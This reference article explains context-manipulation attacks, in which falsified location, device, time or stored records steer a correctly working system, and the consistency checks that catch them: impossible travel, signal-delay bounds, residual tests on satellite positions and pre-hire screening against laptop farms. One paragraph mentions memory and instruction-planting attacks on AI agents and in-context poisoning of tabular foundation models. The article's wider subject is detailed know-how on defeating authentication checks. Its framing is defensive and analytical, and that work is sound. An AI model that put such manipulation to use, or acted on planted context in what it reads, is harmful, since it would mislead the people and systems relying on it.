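# Context-manipulation attacks on AI systems and the consistency checks that detect them

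## What context is and how it can be falsified

Many automated systems read facts about a situation before deciding what to do. A chatbot that reserves some answers for adults reads the user's stated age. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and reading the results, reads notes it saved during earlier work. Such facts (location, time, identity, device, history) make up the system's *context*. A *context-manipulation attack* falsifies one or more of them so that a correctly working system makes the decision the attacker wants. The attacker needs neither access to the model nor a bug in its code.

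ISACA, an association of IT auditors, describes a hospital employee who normally signs in at a workstation on site and then appears on public Wi-Fi in another city. The password is correct, but a thief could have it too, so the hospital's system also checks the login's context: the network address (IP address) that sent the request and the city it points to, the type of device and browser, the time on the device's clock, the account's role, and the record of earlier logins. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a framework for password logins, also uses the travel speed since the last login, the date a device first appeared, mouse movements, and whether the user switched browser tabs before signing in.

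The decision f(c) depends on c, the list of context values. The function f may be a fixed policy, a statistical score or a language model. The decision may be to admit the user, refuse, or require a *step-up check*, an extra proof of identity that the system asks for only when a request looks risky. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe the policy version in guidance for US federal agencies. In this version, the system tests attributes of the person, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against rules. *Risk-based authentication* replaces the rules with a score that rises as a login's context departs further from the user's history.

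An honest c describes the true situation. The attacker leaves that situation unchanged but replaces c with a list c′ that contains at least one false value, and chooses c′ so that f(c′) is the result the attacker wants. The thief is still abroad, but the country field now holds the victim's country.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Spoofing vs. Identity Abuse* (2026) explains that access decisions depend on the integrity of identity attributes and of signals such as device security, IP address and location, so an attacker who spoofs or steals those inputs weakens the whole decision. A more accurate f will rely on a false c′ just as much, unless it also compares the values with one another or with something outside the list.

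### Neighbouring attacks and a narrower use of the term

Context manipulation is related to two better-known attacks on machine learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines *evasion* as modifying a sample that a deployed model has to classify, so that it stays similar to the original but gets a different prediction. For example, an attacker can alter a stop sign so that a vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the model's training data.

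Context manipulation differs from evasion and poisoning in that a flawless model, given the same input, would make the same decision. Evasion exploits an error of the model, since a flawless model would still recognise the altered stop sign. But even a flawless model should admit the user if the falsified context it receives is "usual workstation, usual hour, usual device". If x is the item to be judged, c is the context and f(x, c) is the decision, then evasion changes x, poisoning changes f, and context manipulation changes c.

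The line is less clear for tabular foundation models, which predict something about one row of a table by reading other, labelled rows when they make the prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) places those rows between training data and input data in the sense of the EU's AI Act. If the table is live, a false row affects the next prediction, and an attacker can then delete it along with the trace of the attack. This fits the definition used here, a false record in something the system reads before deciding. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes a harder case, in which the attacker only influences which genuine rows the model reads, so the selection is misleading even though every value is true.

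The term "context manipulation" also has a narrower use. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, introduced it for attacks on AI agents, whose context they take to be the user's prompt, external data, fixed knowledge and the history of interactions. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that browse the web. This sense covers only agents, but it includes more kinds of attack on them, because it counts planted instructions as well as false facts. This reference uses the wider sense, which covers any system that reads facts before deciding. That sense has a precedent in *Contextual Proximity Detection in the Face of Context-Manipulating Adversaries*, where Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015) used the phrase for attackers who alter what a device's sensors pick up.

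### Who can write each value

The *provenance* of a value is where it came from, who could write it, and how it reached the system. Provenance largely determines how hard the value is to falsify. Typing a false age or profession takes no effort, while falsifying a browser's description of itself, its language, or the device's clock requires changing a setting.

A network address is harder to fake. The server sends its replies to the address on the request, so an attacker who wants to receive them has to route traffic through a machine that has that address. *Is This Really You?* (2020), which studied how large websites score logins, expected them to give the IP address the most weight because it is harder to spoof than the other features. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) found that the IP address was the only feature that could be used on its own. Still, an attacker can get an address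 in the right country by subscribing to a VPN, a commercial relay service.

Many attackers do not even appear to be in the victim's country. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, analysed 31.3 million login attempts at the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, made between February 2020 and February 2021. Of the attacks they identified, 97 per cent came from a different country than the victim's.

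The server measures signal delay itself, whereas the user reports everything else on the list. The server sends a packet and measures how long the answer takes, which is called the *round-trip time*. An attacker can lengthen the delay by holding the answer back, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A short delay therefore shows that the answering device is near, while a long one may be due to distance or just a bad connection. Wiefling and colleagues point out that to fake a short delay, the attacker needs access to a device physically located in the target area.

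To falsify a stored record, an attacker needs write access. The attacker may want to change the text, or only its author or date, for example to make an edit appear older than the review that should have caught it. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for governing the documents that AI agents consult, guards against this with a chain of hashes, short codes computed from each version's content, author, date and position. Changing any of these breaks the chain from that point on. This protection works only if someone holds a later hash that the attacker could not also replace, and an intact chain is not evidence that the record was true when it was written.

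| Value | Who can write it | What a false value costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age, role or profession | The person typing | Nothing |
| Browser, language, screen size | Whoever controls the device's software | A changed setting |
| Device clock | Whoever controls the device | A changed setting |
| Network address, and the place inferred from it | The network carrying the request, which the attacker can choose | A relay in the right country; more for one in a particular town |
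| Satellite position reported by a phone | Whoever controls the phone's software, or a transmitter of false signals nearby | Little for the phone's owner; radio equipment for an outsider |
| Sound, temperature or radio signals around a sensor | Anyone who can get close to it unobserved | Cheap equipment and a visit |
| Signal delay | The server measures it; the attacker can only lengthen it | A device in the claimed area |
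| Stored record, with author and date | Anyone with write access to the store | Write access, plus the reference hash if the store keeps one |
| Past behaviour of an account | The service, from what the account does | A stolen or rented account, or long patient use of a new one |

### What a second source adds

A *consistency check* tests whether a claimed value agrees with other evidence that the attacker would also have had to falsify. The check makes an attack harder only to the extent that this other evidence is hard to falsify. Suppose a user claims to be logging in from Oslo, and the system finds that the IP address is Norwegian, the device's clock is set to Oslo time and the browser requests pages in Norwegian. An attacker elsewhere can produce all three matches with one relay and two settings. If the system also requires a round-trip time that only a device in southern Norway could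 achieve, the attacker needs a machine there.

Values that come from the same source do not corroborate one another. In the Telenor data, the country, region, city and network operator all came from the IP address, so they count as one piece of evidence, even when they agree.

Shrestha and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker does reach the second source. They studied systems that unlock something, such as a car, when its key is near. Two accomplices can defeat such a system by relaying messages between the car and a key that is far away. To prevent this, each device records features of its surroundings, such as sound, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, temperature or humidity, and a comparator checks that the two recordings match. This defence works well against attackers who can only relay messages.

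Shrestha and colleagues then let the attacker alter the surroundings. They used household items to hold the temperature at a sensor within 0.3 °C of a chosen value for more than a minute, and adjusted an ordinary router to set the Wi-Fi signal strength that a laptop detected. When attackers controlled several kinds of reading at once, the chance of a wrongful unlock rose many-fold in several configurations. Taking a majority vote among separate judgements sometimes resisted these attacks better than feeding all the readings into one classifier, but it was slightly less convenient for users. The attacks rely on nobody watching, which is a reasonable assumption in an underground car park but much less reasonable at a staffed till.

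Sources can also be accurate and agree with each other while the conclusion drawn from them is false. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) described workers who take remote jobs at Western companies under stolen identities. They pay Americans to keep the employer's laptop running in a private home, and they rent professional networking accounts with years of genuine activity. The laptop really is at an American address, and measuring the round-trip time to it would confirm that. The mistake is to infer that the worker is there too, when the worker is operating the laptop from elsewhere.

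One such worker, whose case at Amazon was reported by Bloomberg (2025), gave himself away through his keystroke delay, which his disguise did not cover. PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff* says that keystrokes from a supposedly US-based hire should have reached Seattle in comfortably less than 100 milliseconds, but his took 110. That margin is too thin for a single reading to prove anything, since Telenor's measurements of mobile phones within a single country typically had a standard deviation of 290 milliseconds. eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* reports that Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told reporters the company would not have found the worker if it had not been looking for North Koreans.

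A system can check context against a source that the attacker does not control. For attributes such as a role or an employer, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends asking the authoritative source, because copies go stale and attackers exploit them. For conduct, the system usually compares new activity with a *behavioural baseline*, a statistical record of how a user, device or group normally acts. To match the baseline, a thief with the right password also has to know the victim's habits.

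### Thresholds and the two error rates

Few checks give a clean yes or no. Most produce a score, and the operator picks a *threshold* above which the system flags the event. Take 100 attacks and 1,000 legitimate logins, each with a risk score from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 60, suppose the system flags 90 of the attacks and 50 of the legitimate logins. Its *true positive rate*, the share of attacks that it flags, is 90 per cent, and its *false positive rate*, the share of legitimate events that it flags by mistake, is 5 per cent. Raise the threshold to 80 and the counts might fall to 70 and 10, or 70 per cent and 1 per cent. Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are real, which depends also on how rare attacks are. (Shrestha and colleagues count the other way round: their "false positive" is an attack that gets through.)

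Even a low false positive rate affects how an operator should treat an alarm. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* describes a check that raises an alarm on 2 per cent of rows when there is no attack, and recommends treating an alarm as a reason to recheck the prediction. The FBI warns that aggressive controls against North Korean workers carry an unusually high risk of false positives, which harm legitimate employees and shut out qualified applicants.

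The Telenor study measured the trade-off between the two rates. Wiefling and colleagues simulated "targeted" attackers who had the victim's password and imitated the victim's location, device and browser. To stop 99.9 per cent of them, the system had to give the median user with twelve logins on record a step-up check at about two logins in three. Stopping 99 per cent required a check at one login in four, and stopping 90 per cent required a check at one login in twelve.

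They also replayed 87 real account takeovers, in which the intruder may have had access to the victim's device or network. The system caught 78 per cent of these while challenging the median user at one login in six. It had to challenge that user at every login to catch 90 per cent, which amounts to ordinary two-factor authentication. The true detection rate may be lower than 78 per cent, because the sample included only takeovers that Telenor's security team had already detected.

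## Network location: proxies, travel speed and signal delay

An internet address is a number that routers use to deliver data, and it doesn't contain a location. To find one, a server looks the address up in a geolocation database, which assigns a country, and usually a city, to each block of addresses. Some internet providers share records of which block serves which area, and IPFYI's *IP Geolocation*, an online guide, ranks these records as the most accurate source. Another source is GPS data from phone apps. If many users on one block are in the same town, the database company can place the block there.

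MaxMind, which compiles the most widely deployed free database and also sells a paid one, tests its data on addresses whose users' locations it already knows. According to its *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide*, MaxMind places 93 per cent of the test addresses in Zambia within 50 km of the user, 88 per cent in Zimbabwe and 73 per cent in Vietnam. It places another 25 per cent of the Vietnamese addresses in a city more than 50 km from the user and gives no city for the remaining 2 per cent.

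These are a vendor's figures for its own product. An employee of the rival company IPinfo wrote on the mailing list of NANOG (2026), a North American association of network operators, that IPinfo would welcome an independent academic benchmark. Another participant wished that a neutral organisation would run one. He had found only a comparison of ten databases, which he assumed was biased.

Some IP geolocation errors come from how networks use addresses. *How Accurate Is IP Geolocation?* (location-with-ip.pages.dev) gives the example of a data centre in Frankfurt that takes over an address block previously used in Amsterdam. Mobile carriers may send a whole country's traffic through one or two gateway cities, and thousands of subscribers across a region can share a single public address. A wrong location may be in the next town or 400 km away, so a rule that requires the correct city will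 challenge some honest users, particularly on mobile networks.

### VPNs and residential proxies

A VPN forwards the user's traffic from its own server, so the website sees that server's address instead of the user's. Many of these servers are in data centres, and geolocation companies can label the servers' addresses as belonging to a VPN or cloud provider. A website can then treat the user's location as unknown.

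A *residential proxy* avoids that label because it relays traffic through a device on someone's home connection. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025), the website receives only the rented home address, so the customer can pass for an ordinary user in almost any major city. Companies also rent these addresses for legitimate work, such as comparing prices across countries.

Some households share their connection for money. Others install an app to which the developer has added relay code, or buy a cheap TV box that already contains malware. The US network operator Lumen points out that a phone with proxy software also makes any café Wi-Fi network it joins part of the proxy service.

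Lumen found an unprotected directory belonging to a card fraudster in Vietnam, which held details of more than 2,000 stolen cards. The fraudster's scripts tested rented IP addresses, discarded those that had a bad reputation or were outside the United States, and selected addresses in particular states. The fraudster preferred a Texas address for a fraud in Texas, so a website that compared the buyer's apparent location with the cardholder's would have found a match.

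Published counts of residential proxy addresses run from 20 million to 250 million, partly because they cover different periods. Riley Kilmer, co-founder of the tracking service Spur, told Krebs on Security that the service had seen 250 million unique addresses in the 90 days to October 2025. Bright Data and Oxylabs, two of the largest providers, dispute Spur's figures for their own networks. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* counted 53 million in 55 days of early 2026, and found that 20 per cent of them were in contact with servers Bitsight runs to catch malware traffic. Lumen sees nearly 20 million on a single day, counting only networks it attributes to malicious software.

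Home IP addresses constantly enter and leave these pools. *The Residential Proxy Problem*, an analysis from January 2026, tracked 170 million of them over 90 days, and each was visible for an average of 4.56 days. This implies that about 9 million (170 million × 4.56 / 90) were visible on a typical day, which is much closer to Lumen's daily figure than the 90-day total is.

The turnover also weakens blocklists. An address used to attack a login page in the afternoon may carry only the homeowner's traffic by the evening. If the website still blocks it, it shuts out a legitimate user who may not know that their device is infected.

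### Actions against proxy networks

In January 2026 Google moved to take down the domains of IPIDEA, which its announcement, *No Place Like Home Network* (2026), called the world's largest residential proxy network. IPIDEA had advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* quoted Google as saying it had seen more than 550 threat groups use the network in a single week that month, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported that Google's action cut the pool of available devices by millions.

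Lumen researchers told CyberScoop (*Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*) that the IPIDEA network was back at nearly half strength within hours of the action against it. By Lumen's measurements, the network was down about 25 per cent of its devices for months, but it passed its old size in early July and now has close to ten million addresses a day. Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the security company Infoblox, saw no reduction in residential proxy use after the action.

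Google (2026) explained this resilience when it acted against a second network, NetNut, on 2 July. It said that an operator that loses its own devices buys capacity from competitors and resells it. The FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains the same day. Krebs (2026), in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, identified NetNut's owner as Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed company, and linked the service to at least two million compromised devices. On 2 November Google announced the dismantling of another supplier, a network of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reported that Google had concluded that the manufacturer itself installed the malware.

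An attacker using a home IP address can still be detected. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection and helped with the IPIDEA action, says in iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* that such an address is less decisive than proxy sellers claim, because a detector has many other signals to work with. Cloudflare has a product to defend, but the point holds for any system that checks more than the address. A rented connection in the right town is enough to fool a system that checks only the address.

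### Impossible travel

*Impossible travel* means two uses of one account so far apart in space and so close in time that no one could have made the journey. The test needs two locations, two times and a speed limit. Haque, Rahman and Sarker (2026), in *Trackly*, a platform that monitors user behaviour, set out the usual calculation. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, a longitude difference Δλ, a latitude difference Δφ and an Earth radius R of 6,371 km, the shortest distance over the surface is

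d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

For Oslo and Singapore, d is about 10,000 km. If an account logs in from Oslo at noon and from Singapore at 2 p.m. Oslo time, its user would have to travel at 10,000 / 2 = 5,000 km/h. Haque and colleagues set the limit at 1,000 km/h, a little above the 800 to 950 km/h of a commercial jet, to allow for geolocation errors.

At short intervals, even that margin is too small. If a user who hasn't moved logs in twice, one minute apart, and one address is misplaced by 50 km, the implied speed is 3,000 km/h. A rule therefore also needs a minimum distance. Datadog's commercial detection rule *PingOne impossible travel authentication attempt* raises an alarm only for trips of more than 500 km at over 1,000 km/h.

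Haque and colleagues detected 298 of 300 impossible journeys in synthetic data, where they had inserted journeys that broke the travel-speed rule. The result shows that the arithmetic works, but it gives little idea of how well the rule works on real users, whose addresses can jump between countries for innocent reasons.

*Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel*, a 2022 post by a Microsoft employee with the username assafyatziv, describes several of these reasons. An employee at home may reach one application directly and another through a company VPN that exits in a different country. A traveller's phone may use hotel Wi-Fi on one continent while its mobile data still exits through the home carrier on another. In both cases the two addresses are genuine and the user has hardly moved.

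Microsoft's system therefore checks more than travel speed. It groups a user's activity into visits, one for each country, and records the browsers and internet providers used in each. If two visits are similar enough, the system raises no alarm. It also ignores most jumps between neighbouring countries, as well as VPN and cloud provider addresses, which do not show where the user is. When a pair of visits still looks impossible, the system compares each with the user's habits and checks whether the user passed a second authentication step or worked on a registered device. It raises an alarm only if at least one visit looks suspicious.

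Failed logins also caused false positives. When an attacker abroad tries a common password on thousands of accounts, each failed attempt adds a distant address to the history of a user whose account is still safe. Microsoft stopped counting failed logins, and this, together with the VPN exclusion and other changes, cut false positives by almost 75 per cent.

The post does not give the original number of alarms or the number of real intrusions that the new exclusions hide, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The exclusions must hide some intrusions, because an intruder who connects through a recognised VPN no longer counts as travelling. Datadog made a narrower version of the same trade-off in September 2025, when it excluded logins from corporate VPNs.

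An attacker can also avoid the alarm by waiting. At 1,000 km/h the trip from Oslo to Singapore takes ten hours, so a login from Singapore the next morning passes. If the attacker uses a residential proxy in Oslo, the check detects no travel. Impossible-travel checks catch attackers who don't try to match the victim's location, and these were the great majority of attackers at Telenor, whose logins Wiefling and colleagues studied.

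### What a short delay proves

The travel test takes both locations from the geolocation database. Signal delay gives the server some evidence of its own. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. In a round trip the signal travels the distance twice, so a device that answers after t milliseconds is at most

d = 200 · t / 2 = 100 · t kilometres

away. An answer after 20 ms puts the device within 2,000 km. The figure assumes a fibre connection. Radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the distance that no technology can exceed is 150 km for each millisecond of round trip, or 3,000 km in this example.

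The device is usually much nearer than the bound, because indirect cable routes, router queues and a phone's wait for its turn to transmit can all add delay. A server gets a tighter bound by measuring several times and keeping the shortest result.

If a server in Oslo receives an answer after 15 ms, the device is within 1,500 km (2,250 km at the speed of light in a vacuum), which rules out Singapore. An answer that takes 150 ms could come from Singapore or from a phone in Oslo with poor reception. The bound is useful only if the server is close to the claimed place. Wiefling and colleagues suggest measuring from content delivery networks, whose servers are already near users in many regions.

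A proxy can answer a simple network probe itself, in which case the measurement gives the distance to the proxy. Wiefling and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by sending a small message that the user's browser has to answer. The message travels from the server through the proxy to the attacker, and the reply returns the same way. If the attacker is in Singapore, a proxy in Oslo can hide their address, but the round trip still takes at least 100 ms over fibre.

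To test the signal on real logins, the researchers used a feature of Telenor's service that let customers confirm their phone number over the mobile network. The service sent a request to the phone and timed the response, which gave 5.1 million measurements, one per login. To reduce the effect of poor reception, they dropped cities with fewer than ten measurements and took the median delay of each remaining city, then used these medians to compare countries.

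Of the 28 pairs among eight countries, 11 differed significantly. Norway differed from the United States, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Malaysia, but not from Germany, neighbouring Sweden or, more surprisingly, distant Myanmar. Among seven Norwegian counties, 9 of 21 pairs differed. These differences are between medians of many cities. A single login offers much weaker evidence because readings within one country typically varied by hundreds of milliseconds. Wiefling and colleagues expect less variation on home and office computers, but they measured only phones.

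Malaysia's delays were among the lowest, although it is about as far from Norway as Singapore is. The operator also ran mobile networks in Malaysia, and the phones there probably communicated with local equipment. A short delay proves that a device is near the machine that timed it, so a service that times its users from several places has to record which place it timed them from.

The researchers also replaced the full address with the delay in a login-scoring system, while still deriving the country and network operator from the address. The system separated attackers from legitimate users almost as well as before. This is weak evidence about deliberate fakery, because the simulated attackers used values from failed logins and nobody in the study tried to imitate a victim's delay. The claim that an attacker would need a device in the target area rests on physics, and the experiment did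 not test it. The experiment also did not test the claim that delay can expose a criminal service that hides behind infected home computers, although the argument is sound, since the traffic has to make the extra trip through those computers.

An attacker with a machine in the right area can satisfy the delay check by running the browser on that machine and controlling it from abroad. The reply then comes from the local machine, and the remote-control traffic takes a separate path that the website never sees. For a victim in Oslo, an attacker in Singapore and a server in Oslo, the checks would give these results:

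| Attacker's method | Location of the address | Implied speed two hours after the victim's login | Shortest possible reply over fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Singapore | 5,000 km/h | 100 ms |
| VPN or residential proxy in Oslo | Oslo | Close to zero | 100 ms |
| Browser on a remotely controlled computer in Oslo | Oslo | Close to zero | A few milliseconds or less |

### The laptop in Arizona

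The North Korean workers in the FBI's warning also rely on remote control, and the local machine is the employer's own laptop. A house that holds the laptops of many such workers is called a *laptop farm*. Gerut (2025), in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*, described one in an Arizona suburb, where investigators in 2023 found 90 laptops arranged to show which worker each belonged to.

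In December 2025, Amazon made public the case of a systems administrator from a staffing agency whose keystroke delay gave him away. The agency believed he lived in Arizona, and the laptop Amazon sent there never left, so its internet address matched its real location. His keystrokes took more than 110 ms, while heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* gives the normal range as a few dozen milliseconds.

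Neither heise nor eSecurity Planet explains exactly what Amazon timed. Each keystroke travelled from the operator abroad to the laptop in Arizona, and from there to Seattle. The laptop could register the keystroke only when it arrived, and a timer started then would have measured only the trip from Arizona to Seattle. That is about 1,800 km, which a signal in fibre covers in 9 ms wherever the operator is. To detect the operator's distance, Amazon must have timed something more, perhaps an exchange over the remote-control connection.

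Amazon has also not published how many keystrokes it measured, how much the delay varied, or how often a bad connection pushes an honest employee's delay above 110 ms. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate the check's false positive rate.

Amazon also had evidence other than the delay. Its security software detected that someone was controlling the laptop remotely, and investigators traced the traffic to China, according to eSecurity Planet. Analysts also recognised the worker's résumé and mistakes in English from earlier cases. Because the laptop had no access to sensitive systems, Amazon could watch the worker for a few days before ending the job.

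The dates in these accounts are hard to reconcile. eSecurity Planet places the detection in 2025. heise reports that the woman who hosted the laptop was sentenced that July to eight and a half years for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. This description matches the Arizona woman in Gerut's article, but investigators had already raided her house in 2023. Either Amazon found the worker earlier than reported, or someone else hosted the laptop.

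Laptop farms have continued to operate. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Nisos had infiltrated a group that ran its work through a laptop farm and used AI in its job interviews. Because these schemes show the laptop's real network location, Amazon now relies heavily on checks before hiring. In *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025), its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said that the company holds more interviews in person, verifies identity at several stages, and uses AI models to search applications for known patterns, including about 200 academic institutions that recur in the workers' résumés.

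Schmidt put the number of blocked attempts at more than 1,800 in December 2025. A year later, the count had roughly doubled to nearly 3,900, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but applicants have also begun using AI to make their invented work histories harder to spot.

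## Physical position: satellite signals, sensors and crowds of phones

A phone can measure its position to within a few metres, far more precisely than its internet address reveals. Ride-hailing apps, scooter rentals and banks act on the position the phone reports, which depends on the radio signals around it.

### How a device finds its position

Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. The receiver's cheap quartz clock is never exactly right, and an error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. Since this error is the same for all satellites, the receiver treats it as a fourth unknown alongside latitude, longitude and altitude. Solving for all four takes signals from at least four satellites. GPS (United States), Galileo (Europe), GLONASS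 (Russia) and BeiDou (China) all work this way, and are collectively called global navigation satellite systems (GNSS).

Walls and tall buildings block these signals, so phones also use Wi-Fi. Every Wi-Fi access point regularly transmits a *beacon*, a short message with its name and hardware identifier, and databases built from data collected by users' phones list where each access point is. The phone looks up the access points it detects, treats a stronger signal as a shorter distance, and calculates the position that best fits those distances. It can do the same with cell towers and Bluetooth devices.

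Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation. A device can estimate its current position by adding up its movements from a known starting point, a method called *dead reckoning*. Each small error carries over into every later position estimate.

| Source | Typical error | How an attacker can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | About 5 m | Broadcast stronger counterfeit signals |
| Wi-Fi and cell towers | 10 to 100 m outdoors, about 5 m indoors | Transmit beacons or tower signals that belong to another place |
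| Internet address and signal delay | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Route the traffic through a relay |
| Motion sensors | Grows with time | Control the device's software |
| The position the phone passes to an app | That of the sources above | Switch on the phone's test-location setting |

The phone's software then fuses these sources into one position. In *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, found that Google's fused position stayed close to the satellite position as long as the satellite signals looked precise, even when Wi-Fi and cell towers indicated a different location. This weighting makes sense when nobody is cheating, because satellites are usually the most accurate source, but it also lets an attacker who controls the satellite position control the fused position.

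### False signals and false settings

The easiest way to falsify a phone's position needs no radio equipment. Android has a test-location setting that lets developers try out an app as if they were elsewhere, and a phone's owner can use it to report any position. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) lists several kinds of people with a reason to do this: "ghost drivers", who simulate a pickup and charge for a trip that never happened; scooter riders who appear to be inside the permitted zone when they are far outside it; and passengers who avoid distance-based fares.

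An outsider has to falsify the signals instead. *GNSS spoofing* means broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position or time. The satellites are about 20,000 km up (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*), so their signals are very weak on the ground and a nearby transmitter can overpower them. *Jamming* only drowns the signals out, and people notice because the receiver stops giving a position, whereas a spoofed receiver seems to work normally.

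Galileo now digitally signs its messages, but most receivers don't check the signatures, and an attacker can record genuine signals and replay them. Wi-Fi beacons have no such protection. Anyone can transmit a beacon with the name and identifier of an access point in another country, and a phone that has lost its satellite signals will rely on it. In the coordinated study, Liu and Papadimitratos carried out this combined attack for less than 50 dollars. Neither Android nor iOS warned the user that the position now came from Wi-Fi alone.

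Banking apps are harder to fool because they compare the satellite position with the Wi-Fi position and the IP address. The researchers also got past this check by falsifying all three so that they agreed.

False data from one source can also corrupt another. Phones that share location data report their satellite position together with the Wi-Fi access points they detect, and location providers use these reports to update their databases. Liu and Papadimitratos saw this corruption at Jammertest 2024, an event in the Norwegian village of Bleik where the authorities permit interference with satellite signals. Positions from Wi-Fi and cell towers are normally within 200 metres of the true location. The organisers spoofed only satellite signals, but most of these positions were 600 to 700 metres off during the attacks, so Wi-Fi was no longer an independent check on the satellite position.

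### Interference with aircraft and ships

The airline association IATA collects data that aircraft record in flight. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025, though the 2025 figure is provisional. A later IATA presentation, Careen's *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, reports that signal-loss events have risen 60 per cent since 2023.

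These figures count lost signals, so they can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep its signal. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing from flight data. Its separate database of incident reports shows a 193 per cent increase in spoofing between 2023 and 2025, against 67 per cent for jamming, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). Some of the increase in spoofing may come from crews learning to recognise and report it.

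A false GPS position can trigger a cockpit warning to pull up when there is no terrain ahead, or suppress the warning when there is. IATA found that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA tells crews to check the GPS position against ground radio beacons, the aircraft's inertial system (a precise set of motion sensors), air traffic control and the view from the window. Careen argues that countries should keep their ground beacons until they have a robust replacement.

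Most of the interference comes from military forces, and it reaches well beyond war zones. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reports a disruption on 9 November 2026. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) describes research that traced powerful interference in Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system.

Interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first, according to an analysis cited by ESA. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks. Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that in November 2026 jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was reaching up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies were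 retraining crews in traditional navigation.

### The residual test

A moving object cannot jump, so software can test each new position against the previous one:

1. Predict the next position from the last accepted position and the measured motion.
2. Subtract the prediction from the reported position. The difference is the *residual*, r.
3. Divide r² by the variance σ², the square of the residual's normal standard deviation.
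4. Reject the report if r²/σ² is above a limit.

A common limit is 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. If errors in honest reports follow a bell curve, 5 per cent are larger than 1.96 standard deviations, so the test rejects one honest report in twenty, or three a minute at one report per second. An operator can raise the limit to 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations. The test then rejects only about one honest report in 370, but it also lets larger false jumps through.

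If the standard deviation is 5 metres, σ² is 25. A false signal that moves the position 40 metres at once scores 1,600 / 25 = 64, and the software rejects it. A shift of 0.5 metres scores 0.25 / 25 = 0.01 and passes. If the software treats the accepted position as correct and predicts the next one from it, another shift of 0.5 metres also scores 0.01. After 100 such shifts the position is 50 metres off, although every score was far below the limit.

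Most software uses a *Kalman filter*, which moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new report, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the filter moves a fifth of the way each time, the residual grows to 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 metres and stays there. The score is then 6.25 / 25 = 0.25, and after 100 shifts the estimate is about 48 metres off.

To detect the drift, the software has to compare the reported positions with an estimate that doesn't drift with them. It can start from a position it has good reason to accept, add the motion measured since then, and compare the result with the current report. The residual is now 50 metres, but its variance also includes the motion sensors' accumulated error. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the score is 2,500 / (25 + 100) = 20, and the software detects the attack. With poor sensors and a standard deviation of 40 metres, the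 score is 2,500 / (25 + 1,600) = 1.5, and the software misses the attack. An aircraft's inertial system can therefore support a much stricter check than a phone's sensors.

### Thousands of ships as witnesses

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio so that others can avoid them. The position comes from GPS, so a ship whose GPS is spoofed broadcasts a false one. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) applied a residual test to the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's position, assuming that it would hold its speed and heading, and flagged any report more than 5 km from the prediction. They also flagged speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the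 reports in half an hour were anomalous.

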